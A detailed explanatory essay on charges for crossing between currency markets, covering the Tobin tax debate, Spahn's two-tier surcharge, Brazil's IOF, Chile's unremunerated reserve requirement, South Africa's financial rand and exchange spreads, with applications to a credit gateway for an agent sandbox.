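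They had called their charge the only politically and economically feasible way to complete the transition to the single currency, yet the euro went ahead without it. Terzi (2003), in *Is a transactions tax an effective means to stabilize the foreign exchange*, attributes this to Germany's clear political will to include the weaker currencies, which anchored traders' expectations.

### When traders expect a large fall

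A small tax seems unlikely to stop anyone who expects a currency to collapse next week. Davidson (1997), in *Are Grains of Sand in the Wheels of International Finance Sufficient*, argued that the usual rates would hardly deter speculators and would probably do more to discourage trade and arbitrage. He had worked through the numbers a year earlier in a paper for Uruguay's central bank, Davidson's *Especulacion cambiaria y dinero internacional*. With a tax of x on each conversion, and other costs and income cancelling out, buying a foreign currency pays if

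expected price / today's price > (1 + x) / (1 − x).

An expected rise of 1 per cent in a currency is enough to cover a 0.5 per cent tax on buying it and selling it again. Davidson estimates that a tax of more than 23 per cent would have been necessary to stop the run on the Mexican peso in the winter of 1994–95, when he says the peso fell by about 60 per cent. The 23 per cent figure fits a 60 per cent rise in the price of a dollar in pesos. If the peso itself lost 60 per cent of its value, a dollar cost two and a half times as many pesos as before, and the tax needed by the same calculation is 43 per cent. A tax at either rate would stop most ordinary business as well.

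The trader does not have to be confident that a currency will fall. If it loses a fifth of its value, foreign money becomes 25 per cent more expensive in that currency. A 1-in-25 chance of such a fall gives an expected gain of 1 per cent, which covers a tax of 0.5 per cent on each of the two conversions, leaving aside interest and her dislike of risk.

Eichengreen and colleagues had conceded much of this, writing that the tax could not protect an obviously wrong exchange rate because the gain from betting on its correction would far exceed the tax. Frankel made the point about monetary autonomy as well. The speculators who broke the European limits in 1992 and 1993 sought returns well above the 47 per cent a year that he thought a small tax could offset. The objection therefore shows that the tax would not prevent currency crises, but it largely does not apply to the tax's more modest purpose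 of allowing small, temporary differences in interest rates.

Terzi goes further and denies that the tax discriminates against short stays. A 1 per cent tax each way raises the return a trader needs by about 2 percentage points, whether she stays for a day or a year. The tax looks enormous for short stays when expressed as a yearly rate, but so does a small currency gain. On this view, the tax deters traders who expect small gains, however long they plan to stay.

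Distinguishing gains from interest and gains from devaluation largely resolves the disagreement. Interest grows with time, so a week's stay earns very little and a flat charge easily wipes it out. A devaluation can deliver its whole gain overnight. Terzi allows that trades with short horizons may often have small expected gains, in which case the tax will mostly fall on short stays in ordinary times. In a crisis, the expected gains from short stays are large, and the tax no longer deters them. The earlier formula for shocks gave the same pattern, since a charge could block only the small ones.

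The tax is weaker still against people who already hold a currency and plan to sell it eventually. A foreign investor with money in Mexico pays the same percentage whether she pulls it out in a panic today or calmly next year, so the charge gives her almost no reason to wait unless she plans to come back. The same is true for the owner of an agent business who always intended to convert its credits into dollars.

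Davidson also objects that the tax would fall more heavily on ordinary trade than on speculation. He cautiously cites a rule of thumb that each sale of goods between countries involves about five currency transactions, as the parties and their banks protect themselves against exchange-rate changes, while a speculative round trip involves two. At 0.5 per cent per conversion, the importer's business would bear up to 2.5 per cent and the speculator's 1 per cent. Frankel's data are roughly consistent with this, since only 18 per cent of currency trades in London and New York in 1995 had a non-financial customer on one side. Dealers passed much of the rest among themselves like a "hot potato". Frankel adds that a large enough tax might end this chain and bring customers together on a central exchange, which would reduce the number of taxable trades. A single gateway that exchanges credits directly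 with each customer avoids the problem, because each customer converts once and pays the tax once.

### Spahn's two rates

In *The Tobin Tax and Exchange Rate Stability*, Spahn (1996) accepted that no single tax rate would work. A tax of 1 per cent on a round trip would not stop investors who expect a 3 per cent devaluation, and a rate high enough to stop them would damage normal business. Spahn instead proposed a permanent tax of about 2 basis points (0.02 per cent) on currency conversions and half that on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate. A heavy surcharge would be added only when the exchange rate left a set corridor.

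The centre of the corridor is a moving average of the rate, with a margin on either side. If a currency has an average price of 100 and the margin is 3 per cent, the corridor runs from 97 to 103. At a price of 98, only the small tax applies. At 90, the price is 7 below the corridor, and the surcharge takes a fixed share of that 7. If the share is 50 per cent, someone converting one unit pays a surcharge of 3.5. (The numbers are invented; Spahn specifies only a constant but high rate.) If the scheme worked perfectly, traders would avoid large swings to avoid the surcharge, so it would raise no money.

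Because the corridor follows the market, the surcharge eventually stops applying after a lasting change in price. Suppose the price has long been 100, the average covers 20 trading days, and the price then drops to 90 and stays there. After 15 trading days, the lower edge of the corridor has fallen below 90 and the surcharge ends. Spahn intended this, since the surcharge was meant to smooth adjustment without preventing it. He also said that the surcharge could not stop speculation set off by sudden fears of default or a political crisis.

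In *Why a Two-Tier Tobin Tax Won't Work*, a reply published alongside Spahn's article, Stotsky (1996) objected that traders who do not know what a conversion will cost would trade less and demand wider spreads even in calm times. To address this uncertainty, Spahn proposed letting traders renegotiate their contracts when the surcharge came into force. He considered this an advantage because speculators could no longer count on completing their deals during an attack. Stotsky also doubted that tax authorities, which usually change rates slowly and under political pressure, could run such a scheme alongside a central bank.

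Neither of them discusses whether traders would rush to convert before the surcharge applied. People leaving the currency for good would have reason to. Suppose the price is 98 and an owner expects it to fall to 90. Without a surcharge, she loses 8 per unit by waiting. With the 50 per cent surcharge, she would receive only 86.5 after the fall, so waiting costs her 11.5. The surcharge thus raises her incentive to sell at once by more than 40 per cent, and if many owners sell early, they drive the price out of the corridor sooner. The danger is greatest when people expect a large fall, because the surcharge starts from zero at the corridor's edge and adds little to the loss from a slight overshoot. Software agents that monitor the corridor could also react much faster than people.

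The calculation differs for a speculator who sells at 98 and hopes to buy the currency back at 90, for a gain of 8. If the surcharge also applies to purchases, she either loses 3.5 of that gain or has to wait about three weeks for the corridor to move down, so she is less likely to sell in the first place. But the same surcharge would apply to a bargain hunter who buys at 90 because she thinks the currency is cheap, and her buying would help bring the price back up. Stotsky's complaint that the tax does not distinguish stabilising from destabilising trades is especially relevant here. Exempting purchases would spare the bargain hunter, but it would also let the speculator keep her profit and leave owners just as eager to get out early.

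If a gateway always exchanges one credit for one dollar, its exchange rate can't leave a corridor, but its operator could tie the surcharge to a price gap instead, such as the difference between the prices of computing time inside and outside the sandbox. The surcharge's rate would then determine whether traders still close large gaps. Suppose the surcharge applies only to the part of a gap above 3 per cent. If it takes half of that excess, a trader facing a 10 per cent gap pays 3.5 per cent and still makes a profit, so she carries the outside price shock into the sandbox. If it takes twice the excess, she would pay 14 per cent to close the same gap, so she stays away. At that rate, closing any gap above 6 per cent is unprofitable, while traders continue to close smaller ones. A flat percentage charge instead deters traders from closing small gaps but not large ones. The drawback of the steeper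 surcharge is that it would cut the sandbox off just when its prices were furthest from those outside, even if the cause was a real shortage.

### Brazil's tax on money coming in

A country can also tax conversions in one direction only. Brazil did so in 2009 through its tax on financial operations (IOF), charging foreigners 2 per cent when they brought in money for shares or fixed-income securities such as bonds. The government wanted to slow the rapid rise of its currency, the real. Chile had pursued a similar aim in the 1990s with compulsory deposits. Spahn (2002), in a report on the two-rate tax, had thought that no government was likely to introduce an asymmetrical tax on capital flows because the administrative problems would be so severe.

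Like Tobin's proposed tax, the charge had the highest annual cost for short-term investments. A 2 per cent tax on entry is equivalent to 2 per cent a year on money invested for one year and 24 per cent a year on money invested for one month. But the tax did not apply to withdrawals, so it gave nervous investors no reason to keep their money in the country.

Brazil's currency, the real, and Brazilian shares both fell sharply after the government imposed the tax, according to a press report quoted on the blog ckmurray. According to the blog, the real regained its strength fairly quickly. The exchange rate alone cannot show whether the real would have risen even further without the tax, a question the blog raises, because interest rates, export prices and investors' appetite for risk were changing too.

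The fall in share prices is also weak evidence that foreigners stayed away. A foreigner who must pay 2 per cent to enter will offer about 2 per cent less for a share, so prices can drop at once even if just as much money arrives afterwards. A better test is to compare the price of the same Brazilian share in São Paulo and in New York, because news about the company or the world economy moves both prices, while the tax affects only purchases in Brazil. If the tax binds, the São Paulo price can fall about 2 per cent below the New York price before a foreigner can profit by bringing in money to buy there.

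## Requiring a deposit on entry: Chile, 1991 to 1998

Under Chile's unremunerated reserve requirement (URR), which Chileans call the *encaje*, people who borrowed abroad left a deposit with the central bank and later got it back, whereas Brazil kept the 2 per cent it charged foreign investors.

The central bank was keeping interest rates high to bring inflation down, and the high rates attracted foreign lenders. Net capital inflows averaged 7.3 per cent of national output from 1990 to 1997, according to *El encaje, los flujos de capitales y el gasto* (2000), a study by two of the bank's officials, Le Fort and Lehmann. Edwards, in *International Capital Flows and the Emerging Markets*, describes the authorities' three aims: to slow the inflow and shift it towards longer loans, to hold back the rise of the peso, and to keep Chilean interest rates well above foreign ones. The third aim, like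 Tobin's proposal, involved a looser link between two loan markets.

### Who had to deposit, and for how long

From June 1991, a company that borrowed $100 abroad had to deposit $20 at the central bank, in the currency of the loan. The bank held the deposit for the length of the loan, with a minimum of three months and a maximum of a year. A borrower could instead pay a fee at the start. The bank charged this fee as a discount on a promissory note and first set the discount at Libor, the interest rate at which banks in London lent dollars to one another.

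The central bank revised the rule repeatedly. The main steps below come from the chronology in *Controls on Capital Inflows* (De Gregorio, Edwards and Valdés, 2000). Other accounts place the general increase to 30 per cent at least a month earlier.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 20% deposit on new foreign loans |
| January 1992 | Same rule for foreign-currency deposits in Chile |
| May 1992 | One-year deposit, whatever the length of the loan; 30% for bank credit lines |
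| August 1992 | 30% generally; fee discount of Libor plus 2.5 points |
| October 1992 | Fee discount of Libor plus 4 points |
| January 1995 | Deposits in US dollars only |
| July 1995 | Extension to secondary purchases of Chilean shares through depositary receipts |
| December 1995 | Exemption for foreign loans used outside Chile |
| December 1996 | Exemption for loans under $200,000 |
| March 1997 | Exemption limit down to $100,000 |
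| June 1998 | 10% deposit |
| September 1998 | 0% deposit |

In July 1995 Chile extended the deposit requirement to foreigners who bought existing Chilean shares and held them as American depositary receipts. These certificates trade in New York and represent shares in a foreign company. Such secondary purchases brought money into Chile without financing anything new. When a Chilean company issued new shares as receipts, it raised fresh capital and owed no deposit. The extension also made it possible for the price of the same share to differ between Santiago and New York.

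Direct investment, such as building a mine or a factory, remained exempt from the deposit, according to the IMF's 1998 survey *Chile's Experience with Capital Controls*. A separate rule made foreign investors keep their capital in Chile for at least three years, reduced to one year in 1992. De Gregorio and colleagues call this rule very important but leave it out of their analysis, so some of the effect they attribute to the deposit may be due to the minimum stay.

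### What the deposit cost

Suppose a company borrows $100 abroad for a year at 6 per cent and has to deposit 30 per cent. It can use only $70 but pays interest on the full $100. The $6 of interest is 8.57 per cent of the $70, so the deposit has added 2.57 percentage points to the cost of the loan. With a deposit share u and a yearly interest rate i, the company pays i / (1 − u) on its usable money instead of i, and the difference is

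cost of a one-year deposit = i × u / (1 − u).

After the first year the company gets its $30 back and can lend or invest it, so the deposit costs nothing more. If the company repays the loan after three months, the central bank still keeps the $30 for the full year. The total cost is therefore about the same for short and long loans, and the yearly cost is that total divided by the length of the loan in years. The table compares the original rule with the later one, at 6 per cent interest and without compounding.

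| Length of loan | Yearly cost, 1991 rule (20%) | Yearly cost, later rule (30% for one year) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 4.5% | 30.9% |
| Three months | 1.5% | 10.3% |
| Six months | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| One year | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Three years | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Five years | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The 1991 rule treated three-month and one-year loans almost alike, because the deposit ended when the loan did. The bias against short loans came mostly from the 1992 change that fixed the deposit period at a full year. De Gregorio and colleagues give a lower figure for a 90-day loan, about 7 per cent a year, but that figure implies an interest rate of about 4 per cent, not the 6 per cent they state.

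At first, the alternative fee was a better deal than the deposit. With Libor at 6 per cent, a 6 per cent discount on the $30 deposit for a $100 loan comes to about $1.80. This equals the interest lost on the deposit, but the borrower has $98.20 to use instead of $70. At Libor plus 4 points, the fee is about $3, or 3.1 per cent of the usable $97, so a borrower who could spare the cash was better off making the deposit.

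The deposit thus worked like a flat fee on entry, and its yearly cost fell the longer the money stayed, as with the currency taxes discussed earlier. Le Fort and Lehmann show that, because leaving was free, this creates a one-sided no-arbitrage band for interest rates. If investors expect no change in the exchange rate, foreign money comes in only when the Chilean rate exceeds the foreign rate plus a premium for Chile's risk by more than the cost of the deposit. Money starts to leave as soon as the Chilean rate falls below the foreign rate plus that premium.

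Unlike a percentage tax, the charge also changes with interest rates. At 3 per cent interest, the 30 per cent deposit costs 1.3 per cent, and at 12 per cent it costs 5.1 per cent. Eichengreen and colleagues had seen this as an advantage of their own deposit scheme, in which the cost followed domestic interest rates. But Chile's deposits were in foreign currency, so their cost followed foreign rates. The charge was therefore lowest when American rates were low and investors were looking for better returns elsewhere. To keep the cost at 2.6 per cent with interest at 3 per cent, the central bank would have needed a 46 per cent deposit.

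### Interest rates, exchange rate and inflows

De Gregorio and colleagues tested whether the deposit achieved its aims. The central bank tended to tighten the rule when inflows were high, so a simple comparison could make the deposit seem to attract money. To reduce this problem, they used values from earlier quarters to predict the current values of their explanatory variables. They analysed 40 quarters between 1988 and mid-1998 and controlled for interest rates, expected changes in the exchange rate, economic growth, the current account and Chile's credit rating.

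De Gregorio and colleagues found that the deposit reduced short-term inflows by between 0.5 and 1 per cent of national output a quarter. It had no clear effect on total inflows, which suggests that longer-term money replaced the short-term money. But a one-point rise in the cost of the deposit reduced short-term inflows about five times as much as a one-point fall in the interest advantage, or more, although an investor should care equally about both. They suggest that they may have measured expected exchange rates badly, or that borrowers relabelled short-term loans as long-term ones.

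A second test used monthly data from January 1991 to mid-1998 and a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the previous month's values of all of them. It let interest rates and the exchange rate respond to the deposit as well. De Gregorio and colleagues estimated the effects of a permanent 30 per cent deposit as follows:

- Chilean interest rates rise by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.
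- Short-term inflows fall by about $750 million, while long-term inflows rise by about $1.3 billion.
- The peso is about 2.5 per cent weaker after adjusting for inflation.

They put the average cost of the deposit at about 1.75 per cent a year, so roughly four fifths of it would have shown up in Chilean interest rates. This share is an extrapolation, because the changes in their data faded within about eight months and they had to scale up the effects to represent a permanent rule. They concluded that the evidence did not show a significant long-run effect on the interest differential. Their earlier study had suggested the opposite effect on the exchange rate, a slightly stronger peso.

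The deposit, which amounted to a charge of two or three percentage points, could explain only part of the gap between Chilean and foreign interest rates. De Gregorio and colleagues report that Chilean investments returned between 5 and 16 percentage points a year more than foreign ones between 1991 and 1997, after inflation and exchange-rate changes. The rest of the gap presumably reflected risk, the minimum-stay rule and a peso that kept rising.

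The evidence on maturity is stronger, but it depends on how maturity is measured. Short-term debt fell from 19 per cent of Chile's foreign debt in 1990 to 5 per cent in 1997. The share was still 18 per cent in 1994, so the fall fits the tightening of 1995 better than the introduction of the rule. These Chilean figures are based on a loan's original length. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects data from lending banks, instead uses the time left until repayment, so it counts a five-year loan in its last year as short-term. By that measure, the IMF notes, half of Chile's foreign bank debt was due within a year at the end of 1997. That was still less than in Thailand (66 per cent) or South Korea (63 per cent), both then in financial crisis.

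### Studies that found a larger effect

Le Fort and Lehmann reached a more favourable conclusion. They also used quarterly data, from 1990 to 1997, but added a measure of the supply of foreign capital to Latin America, adjusted for Chile's relative risk. Many investors were discovering emerging markets in those years, so inflows could rise even while the deposit held some back. After accounting for this, they estimated that each extra percentage point of deposit cost reduced inflows by about 5 per cent within three quarters. They calculated that raising the deposit by ten percentage points, or holding it for four more months, would add roughly one percentage point to the cost.

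They then simulated the central bank abolishing the deposit at the start of 1996. In the simulation, inflows were higher by about 6 per cent of national output in 1996 and 1997, and the current-account deficit reached about 7 per cent instead of 5. The inflow figure is hard to reconcile with their main estimate. They put the cost of the deposit at about three percentage points, so removing it should have raised inflows by about 15 per cent. Inflows on their measure were about 18 per cent of output in 1996, so a 15 per cent rise would have been less than 3 per cent of output.

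Le Fort and Lehmann's estimate also depends on their assumption that the deposit's cost and the interest advantage had equal and opposite effects on inflows. They made this assumption because the cost and the advantage moved together, which made it difficult to separate their effects. Without it, the estimated long-run effect of the deposit was several times larger and that of the interest advantage was close to zero. They admit that they started from the belief that the deposit worked to some extent.

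*Capital Controls in Chile*, another central bank working paper, by Gallego, Hernández and Schmidt-Hebbel, found that the controls widened the interest rate gap, reduced net inflows and lengthened the maturity of debt, without significantly changing the real exchange rate. Part of the effect was temporary. *The Chilean-Style of Capital Controls* (2004) also found that the deposit gave the central bank more freedom in setting monetary policy and affected both the volume and the maturity of inflows, despite evasion. By contrast, *The Effectiveness of Capital Controls*, by Valdés-Prieto and Soto (1998), found that short-term money exempt from the deposit fully replaced short-term money subject to it. It concluded that the rule had failed to give the central bank more control over interest rates.

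Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Valdés-Prieto and Soto looked at net short-term credit to private borrowers, while Le Fort and Lehmann looked at gross long-term inflows. The studies also deal differently with the central bank's habit of tightening the rule when inflows rose. Le Fort and Lehmann treat the deposit rate as independent of inflows, but that would normally hide an effect of the deposit, so it does not explain why they found a larger one. Their measure of the supply of foreign capital may explain it, since De Gregorio and colleagues tried a measure of flows to Latin America and found that it made no significant difference.

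Total inflows can also be a misleading measure of the rule's effect. Ffrench-Davis and Villar, in *Capital Account Regulations in Chile and Colombia*, cite an argument by Villar and Rincón that a charge on inflows should raise domestic interest rates, which then attract more money. Total inflows may therefore end up unchanged even though the charge has weakened the link between the two loan markets. The monthly estimates of De Gregorio and colleagues fit this argument, since they show higher interest rates and nearly unchanged total inflows. The argument does not explain their quarterly result, which held the interest gap constant.

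Ffrench-Davis and Villar cite 1992 as an example of the rule giving the central bank more freedom to set interest rates. The United States was cutting interest rates to fight a recession while Chile's economy was overheating. Chile increased the deposit and raised its own interest rates. This episode shows why the central bank wanted the rule, but a single episode cannot show what would have happened without the deposit.

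### Evasion and the widening of the rule

De Gregorio and colleagues describe "a war of sorts" between the authorities and private investors. As investors found ways around the deposit, the central bank extended the rule to cover those methods.

Borrowers could legally reduce the cost of the deposit by making it in yen. Until 1995, they could at times choose the deposit's currency, and interest rates were much lower in yen than in dollars. If the dollar rate was 6 per cent and the yen rate 2 per cent, depositing yen reduced the cost of the 30 per cent deposit from 2.6 to about 0.9 per cent. The borrower could remove the exchange-rate risk by agreeing in advance on a price for changing the yen back into dollars. De Gregorio and colleagues found that borrowers used this option only in the second half of 1994, and in January 1995 the central bank began to require dollars.

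Investors could also present financial investments as direct investment, which was exempt. In October 1996, the committee that approved direct investment began to consider only productive projects. Borrowers could similarly use the exemption for small loans by splitting a large loan into several small ones. The central bank set a yearly limit of $500,000 per borrower in December 1996 and cut it to $100,000 three months later.

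Some money probably came in without being recorded as a loan. Quirk and Evans, in a study cited by the IMF, observed that recorded short-term inflows fell in 1991, while unexplained items in Chile's international accounts and false invoicing of trade both rose sharply. An exporter, for example, could avoid the deposit by overstating the price of her goods to bring in extra money.

To allow for all this, De Gregorio and colleagues built an index of the rule's strength. It returned to 1 each time the central bank closed a loophole, then slowly declined as investors found the next one. They chose the rate of decline by judgement. With the index, the deposit's estimated effects were generally somewhat stronger, which supports the idea that the rule weakened between revisions. Le Fort and Lehmann estimate that the central bank still earned between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of national output a year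 from the rule between 1992 and 1997, so evasion was far from complete.

De Gregorio and colleagues attribute the rule's survival partly to Chile's long experience with such controls and its low corruption. They recommend making such a rule as neutral as possible, because every exemption encourages people to spend effort qualifying for it.

### The cost to smaller firms

A large company could avoid most of the yearly cost by issuing a ten-year bond abroad. Small and new firms usually could not, and had to borrow for shorter periods at home, where the deposit helped keep interest rates high. De Gregorio and colleagues mention this bias but do not measure it.

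Forbes (2003), in *One Cost of the Chilean Capital Controls*, tested whether the deposit left listed companies short of finance. She used two methods to check whether a firm's investment depended on anything besides its prospects. If two firms have equally good opportunities but the one with more cash invests more, a shortage of finance is probably holding the other back. Smaller listed firms showed significant signs of such a shortage while the deposit was in force, and the signs weakened as firm size increased. She found no such shortage in any group, and no relationship with size, before or after that period.

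The timing makes the deposit a plausible cause, although Chile's high interest rates in the same years may also have hurt small firms more than large ones. The study covers only listed companies, which are fairly large by Chilean standards, so it leaves out the smallest businesses. *The Microeconomic Evidence on Capital Controls* (Forbes, 2005), a later survey of research on several countries, again found that capital controls tend to make finance scarcer and more expensive, especially for smaller firms.

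A newer study, *Welfare Effects of Capital Controls*, uses a mathematical model of the Chilean economy to examine how such a charge affects the distribution of capital among firms. In the model, some firms are already too small because they cannot borrow enough, and the charge adds another distortion. According to the study, theory alone cannot determine whether the charge leaves people better or worse off, because one distortion can partly offset the other.

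### Why Chile cut the deposit to zero

The Asian financial crisis of 1997 reversed the flow of money. By mid-1998 the peso was under pressure to fall, and a rule designed to keep foreign money out had lost its purpose. The central bank reduced the deposit to 10 per cent in June and to zero in September. Keeping the deposit would have discouraged lenders who might have replaced the departing money.

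The deposit could not stop the outflow because it applied only to money entering Chile. Private capital other than direct investment had flowed into the country at about $2.4 billion a year from 1990 to 1997, according to Ffrench-Davis and Villar. About $8 billion left in 1998 and 1999. Much of this was Chilean money, since the authorities had allowed private pension funds to invest more abroad, and the funds did so when they expected the peso to fall. The funds' net outflow was almost 5 per cent of national output.

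Longer loans gave less protection than their advocates had hoped. Private foreign debt rose from about $12 billion at the end of 1994 to $26 billion at the end of 1998, though only $1 billion of the 1998 total was short-term by original maturity. Ffrench-Davis and Villar explain that companies with long-term dollar debts still bought dollars to protect themselves when the peso weakened. They fault the central bank for not raising the deposit above 30 per cent when inflows surged in 1996 and 1997.

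Chile had also required deposits between 1978 and 1982, and had banned foreign loans of under two years. Edwards reports that almost no short-term money came in, yet in 1982 Chile suffered a currency and banking crisis in which output fell by 14 per cent. He blames poor supervision of the banks, which had borrowed heavily abroad at longer terms. He thinks better banking rules protected Chile in the 1990s more than the deposit did. Ffrench-Davis and Villar give the deposit more credit, arguing that Chile's longer-term debt helped it through the Mexican crisis of 1995 almost unharmed. Both explanations could be right, but Chile had the better banking rules and the deposit at the same time in 1995, so its experience cannot show how much each contributed.

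*How Effective Are Capital Controls?* (Edwards, 1999), a broader historical review, concludes that Chilean-style controls can lengthen the maturity of foreign debt but do less for other aims. Later research has focused more on whether controls make crises less likely or less severe. *Capital Controls* (Erten, Korinek and Ocampo, 2021) reviews the evidence in these terms because borrowers have little reason to consider how their debts add to the danger for everyone else. It also discusses ways to deal with a problem that plagued the Chilean studies, which is that governments impose controls in response to the flows they want to change. Several governments, it reports, now tighten controls during booms and relax them during busts. Chile relaxed its deposit requirement in the bust but had not tightened it during the preceding boom.

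### A deposit as security against misconduct

For a gateway operator, a deposit has an advantage over a tax because the operator holds a large sum that still belongs to the user. Suppose interest is 4 per cent a year. A user who brings in $125 and leaves $25 on deposit for a year can spend $100 and loses $1 of interest, the same as under a 1 per cent tax. But the operator can refuse to return the $25 if her agents commit fraud or flood the market with false orders. In general, the deposit is 1/i times the interest an honest user loses each year, where i is the annual interest rate, so here it is 25 times.

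Chile returned the deposit to everyone, so its experience does not show how well the threat of losing it would deter misconduct. A deposit of $25 will not deter someone who expects to gain $1,000 by fraud, and it has no hold on her once it is returned at the end of the year. The operator would also need rules for proving misconduct, and users would need to trust the operator to return the money.

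A deposit also costs more for users who find it harder to borrow. A large company that pays 4 per cent interest loses $1 on the $25, while a small one that pays 15 per cent loses $3.75. A percentage tax would charge both the same. Paying interest on deposits would save both companies the same amount, so the gap would remain. It would also lower the charge on crossing without reducing the security, so the operator could set the two separately, using a small tax to loosen the link between prices in the two markets and an interest-bearing deposit to discourage misconduct. Letting users pay a fee instead, as Chile did, would remove that deterrent for those who chose the fee, because they would have no deposit to forfeit.

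## Setting a spread between buying and selling rates

A gateway can also build its charge into the exchange rate. Suppose it sells credits at $1.01 and buys them back at $0.99. A trader gets 99.01 credits for $100 but needs 101.01 credits to get $100 back. Something that costs $100 outside can therefore cost anything between 99.01 and 101.01 credits inside without making arbitrage profitable. A 1 per cent tax in each direction produces almost exactly the same range. The operator can also charge in only one direction. If it sells credits at $1.00 and buys them back at $0.98, only people converting credits to dollars pay the charge.

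A tax and a spread of the same size affect a trader equally, but different parties control them. Taxes usually go to a government, which needs time to change them, while the operator of a gateway keeps the spread and can change it the same day. In April 2025, Linden Lab, which runs the virtual world Second Life, cut its fee for buying the world's currency to one cent for two days, according to SL Newser's *Linden Buy Fees Reduced to One Cent Until Friday* (2025).

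Because the operator keeps the money, it also has an interest in how wide the spread is. Suppose, for illustration, that users would convert $10 million a month if conversion were free, and that each percentage point of cost deters $1 million of that. A charge of 2 per cent then earns $160,000 a month, 5 per cent earns $250,000 and 8 per cent earns $160,000. A profit-seeking operator would choose 5 per cent, even if the right charge for loosening the price link was 2 or 8 per cent. In a panic, when people will pay far more to get out, the most profitable spread would be wider still. This would deter some conversions, but the operator would profit from a crisis that its own mistakes may have caused.

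### South Africa's two rands

Some governments have kept a dual exchange rate for their currency, with one rate for importers and exporters and another for people moving capital. South Africa had such a system from September 1985 to March 1995, after several earlier versions. Foreign banks had refused to renew their short-term loans to the country, and the government responded by suspending repayment of about 60 per cent of its foreign debt and restricting what foreign investors could do with their money.

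A foreigner who sold South African shares received "financial rands". *Statement issued by Mr C.F. Liebenberg, Minister of Finance* (Liebenberg, 1995) explained that she could reinvest them in South Africa or sell them to another foreigner, but could not exchange them at the commercial rate that importers and exporters used. She could take her money out only if another foreigner bought her financial rands, so their price fell until someone was willing to buy. The system therefore limited how much money left and let the market set the charge, which was the financial rand's discount to the commercial rate. Unlike a fixed charge, this discount could grow when more foreigners wanted to leave.

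The financial rand traded at an average discount of 29.3 per cent to the commercial rand, according to *A Tale of Two Exchange Rates* (Eun, Kılıç and Lai, 2012). A commercial rand was worth 38.2 US cents on average and a financial rand 26.7 cents. The discount widened when the gold price fell in 1988 and narrowed after Nelson Mandela's release in 1990. It widened again in 1992, when the Reserve Bank let South African companies use financial rands to buy businesses abroad, which increased the supply of financial rands on the market.

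The discount was a heavy exit charge for foreigners who had already invested, but it was closer to a subsidy for new investors, who bought with cheap financial rands and received interest and dividends at the commercial rate. At the average rates, a bond that cost 100 rands and paid 10 rands a year cost a foreigner $26.70 and paid her $3.82, a return of 14.3 per cent instead of 10. *Capital Controls and Foreign Investor Subsidies*, by Schaling, Huizinga and Van der Windt, therefore treats a dual exchange rate as a tax or subsidy on international capital income.

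A South African government commission of inquiry later described the financial rand as a shock absorber for the commercial rand, and the daily movements of the two rates fit this description. Eun and colleagues estimate that the variance of the financial rand's daily changes was nine times that of the commercial rand's, so its typical daily movement was about three times as large. Some of this difference had other causes. The Reserve Bank intervened more actively to steady the commercial rate, and the suspension of debt payments kept much money from leaving the country at all.

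Eun and colleagues also tested whether the two rates were cointegrated, meaning that they would return to a stable relationship after drifting apart. They found no sign that they were, and concluded that the system had separated the two markets effectively. Less than ten years of data is short for such a test, but a discount that averaged 29 per cent is hard to explain if traders could move freely between the two rates.

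### Moving transactions to the better rate

The gap gave traders a strong reason to cheat. At the average rates, 100,000 financial rands cost $26,700. Anyone who could pass them off as commercial rands could sell them for $38,200, a profit of 43 per cent. In false invoicing, for example, an importer could overstate a foreign bill, get extra dollars at the commercial rate to pay it, and use the surplus abroad to buy financial rands.

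Eun and colleagues attribute the system's survival to strict supervision, based partly on private correspondence with Reserve Bank officials. Only a few banks could deal in foreign currency. They recorded every transaction, and the Reserve Bank made spot checks. Banks also stamped all foreigners' assets, which could be sold only through an authorised bank and only to other foreigners.

Other accounts of the supervision are more critical. *Apartheid grand corruption*, a report on crime among the country's elite, describes how Albert Vermaas, a Pretoria lawyer, took R100 million out of the country and brought R92 million back in a "round tripping" scheme. He was sentenced to 18 years in prison in 1996 for this and other frauds. An official inquiry, the Harms Commission, found that the Reserve Bank had either not read extensive paperwork on his dealings or had read it uncritically. Senior officials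 disagreed about whether the Reserve Bank or the customs service was responsible for checking foreign transactions. In *S v African Bank of South Africa Ltd and Others* (1988), a case in the Witwatersrand Local Division, a bank and four other defendants also faced charges of fraud and exchange-control offences over dealings in financial rands.

Belgium had a similar system from 1955 to 1990, with an official market for trade and a free market for capital. But a 1988 study by Gros, cited by Eun and colleagues, found that the gap between the two rates moved towards zero except in periods of great turbulence. Gros argued that illegal arbitrage eventually defeats any dual exchange rate. If so, even an imperfect separation may absorb a sudden shock for a while, because traders need time to arrange false invoices. *Risk Neutrality and the Two-Tier Foreign Exchange Market* (1989) tested a model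 in which Belgian policy has no influence on the gap, and could not reject it.

Traders could also weaken the separation, without breaking it, by changing the timing of payments, as Reding and Viaene (1995) point out in *Capital Controls and International Trade Finance in a Dual Exchange Rate Regime*. If traders expect the official rate to fall, exporters wait before bringing their foreign earnings home and importers pay their bills early. If a country's monthly imports and exports are each worth $1 billion, and exporters wait a month while importers pay a month ahead, the central bank has to find an extra $2 billion that month, even though every payment is for real trade. Belgium responded by limiting how early or late traders could pay, for example to three months before a transaction and six months after it. Agents that sell services to people outside a sandbox could shift their payments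 too, by selling subscriptions in advance or leaving bills open.

### Closing the gap

South Africa tried twice to go back to a single rate. It merged the two rates in February 1983, and the rand fell sharply, partly because the gold price was dropping and foreigners were selling their investments. The government brought the financial rand back two and a half years later.

Most of the pressure had gone by the second attempt, in March 1995. Other countries had lifted their sanctions, foreign money had been flowing in since mid-1994, and the discount had been below 10 per cent for more than three weeks. Liebenberg added that in normal times the system might discourage new foreign investment. The merger had little effect on the rand's overall value. The South African Reserve Bank's *Quarterly economic review* attributed this to the low discount beforehand.

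Traders had probably helped to close the gap. Someone who bought financial rands at a 10 per cent discount would gain 11 per cent when the rates merged, so any sign that the merger was near gave people a reason to buy. Liebenberg acknowledged that speculation had influenced the rates. The Mail & Guardian reported that Chris Stals, the governor of the Reserve Bank, had earlier said there was no timetable for the merger.

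The Belgian authorities abolished their system in March 1990, when it was "already meaningless in practice", according to Financial Forum's *Twenty five years of the euro*.

### Fees in automated market makers

A gateway can set its rates with an automated market maker instead of an official. This is a program that holds a pool of two assets and calculates prices from the amounts in the pool. A common version keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool holds 500,000 credits and $500,000, someone who takes out 5,000 credits has to put in $5,051, because 495,000 times 505,051 is roughly the original product. The next credit then costs about $1.02.

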